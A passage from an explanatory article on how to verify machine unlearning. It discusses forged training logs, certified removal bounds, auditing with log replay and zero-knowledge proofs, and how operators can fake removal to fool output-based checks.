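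Replacing one photo in a batch is easier, but the forged error varied from about ten to nearly 100,000 times the honest error. The forged error was smallest when the model already had a low loss on the photo, because such a photo barely changes the weights. Early in training, the loss is usually high and a good replacement is hard to find. The photo appears once in every pass through the data, so the forger has to find good replacements in the early passes too.

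Choosing the threshold is still difficult. For a digit classifier similar to the one Thudi and colleagues used, an honest operator's errors were about $10^{-8}$ on the same graphics card and $10^{-7}$ between different cards. In a mode meant to make computation repeatable, they were zero on the same card but $10^{-6}$ between cards. An auditor who accepts only $10^{-8}$ would therefore reject some honest operators, but raising the threshold to $10^{-6}$ might let through forgeries as good as those Thudi and colleagues reported.

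Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, ask how common suitable replacements are. Under certain assumptions about the model, they prove that the volume of possible samples that match a given gradient to within $\tau$ shrinks roughly in proportion to

$$\tau^{(d-r)/2}$$

where $d$ is the number of values in a sample, such as its pixels, and $r$ is a smaller number that depends on the model. If $d - r$ is 10, a tolerance ten times as strict makes the volume 100,000 times smaller. A forger would therefore need very unusual data, which an auditor could look for with statistical tests.

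These replies make forging much less worrying as a practical attack, at least for careful auditors and the methods known so far, but they don't refute the logical point. If two users uploaded the same photo, an operator could swap one copy for the other in the log with no error, and neither copy would look unusual.

### Certified removal

If unlearning belongs to a procedure, one response is to prove something about the procedure. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues proposed such a guarantee in 2019 under the name certified removal. Let $A$ be the training algorithm, $D$ the training data, $x$ the sample to remove and $U$ the removal procedure. For every set $S$ of possible models, the guarantee requires

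$$P\big(U(A(D), D, x) \in S\big) \le e^{\varepsilon}\,P\big(A(D \setminus x) \in S\big) + \delta$$

and the same inequality with the two probabilities exchanged. The first probability describes models that trained on $x$ and then unlearned it, and the second describes models retrained without it. The number $\varepsilon$ limits how much the two can differ, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for exceptions. If both are zero, the distributions are identical and unlearning is exact.

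Because $S$ can be any set of models, the guarantee covers every test, including relearning and tests nobody has invented yet. Suppose a membership test would flag a photo in 20% of retrained models. If $\delta$ is negligible and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, the test will flag it in between about 18% and 22% of unlearned models. The lower limit restricts over-forgetting. The upper limit rises to about 54% when $\varepsilon$ is 1, and there is no useful limit when $\varepsilon$ is 5.

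The inequality is hard to prove for a useful model. Guo and colleagues proved it for linear models with a convex loss, which gives training a single lowest point to aim for. When a sample is removed, their procedure estimates how that point moves and adjusts the weights in one step. Random noise added during training hides the remaining error. The adjustment requires inverting a matrix with one row and one column per weight, which is impractical for a large network. The noise can reduce accuracy, and errors build up over many removals until the operator has to retrain. For a neural network, an operator can certify the last layer alone, provided the earlier layers were never trained on the private data.

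Training with differential privacy from the start gives a similar guarantee without any removal step, but it can greatly reduce accuracy, as it did in the experiments by Xue and colleagues.

Certified removal also has limits that a smaller $\varepsilon$ doesn't remove. It wouldn't protect Anna in the clinic example even if $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ were both zero. The certificate applies only if the operator ran the certified procedure, and Thudi and colleagues point out that someone still has to check this.

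### Auditing the procedure

The most direct check is to replay the training log. The operator has to save the weights and the batch at each step, and the auditor needs the private training data and suitable hardware. Suliman and colleagues used a classifier with 5.7 million weights, which takes up about 23 megabytes at standard precision, so saving it at each of 10,000 steps would require about 230 gigabytes. The auditor can save time by recomputing a random selection of steps, but may miss a few forged ones.

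The operator can give the auditor a cryptographic proof that a specified computation ran on specified data, which the auditor can check without repeating the computation. A zero-knowledge proof does this without revealing the data or the weights. Thudi and colleagues consider verifiable computation promising but note that it doesn't prevent forging by itself, because an operator could give a valid proof of a training step on a dishonestly chosen batch, so the auditor would also need control over where the data comes from. They expect verification to be too demanding for ordinary users and suggest that a regulator could check on their behalf. *zkUnlearner* (2025) combines zero-knowledge proofs with defences against two known ways of choosing forged batches.

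Users can also prepare a check before training by planting a distinctive pattern in their own data. If the model still reacts to the pattern after the operator claims to have removed the data, the claim is doubtful. This works only for people who planned ahead, and a model that no longer reacts to the pattern may still retain other data they contributed.

### Deceiving a verifier

Most output tests assume that the operator is honest. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey of verification methods, considers an operator who controls the training data, logs and final model and wants to pass the check without removing anything. In *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* (2024), Zhang, Chen and colleagues sorted existing checks into two types and designed ways for an operator to pass both while keeping information from the data that was meant to be removed.

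An operator who knows which samples a user will check can adjust the model's answers on those samples alone. To make this harder, *Really Unlearned?* (2024) proposes checking pairs of samples where one influences the model's output on the other. The user needs only the model's outputs and some knowledge of its design.

In *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) give the clearest evidence against output tests. They faked the removal of a class by changing only the classifier's last layer, and of individual images by leaving the model untouched and substituting different answers for those images. Output-based checks accepted the fakes about 97% of the time, although the model's internal features had not changed.

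Zhou, Zhu and Liu propose examining those features instead. Their verifier runs the original and the unlearned model on the removed samples and measures four kinds of change, such as whether a photo still has the same nearest neighbours among other photos. It makes the same measurements on retained samples to allow for general changes to the model. It accepts the removal only if at least two of the four measures show a change specific to the removed samples. It was correct in 98.9% of cases in one group of experiments and 94.9% in another, and rejected more than 99% of the fakes.

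This method requires access to both models' internal features, and it assumes that those features come from the model the operator has submitted. A change concentrated on the removed photos is evidence that the operator changed the model because of them, but it doesn't show that their influence is gone, which is what a user would want to know. An edit that removes only half of a photo's influence, or pushes its features far beyond where retraining would leave them, could also produce such a change.
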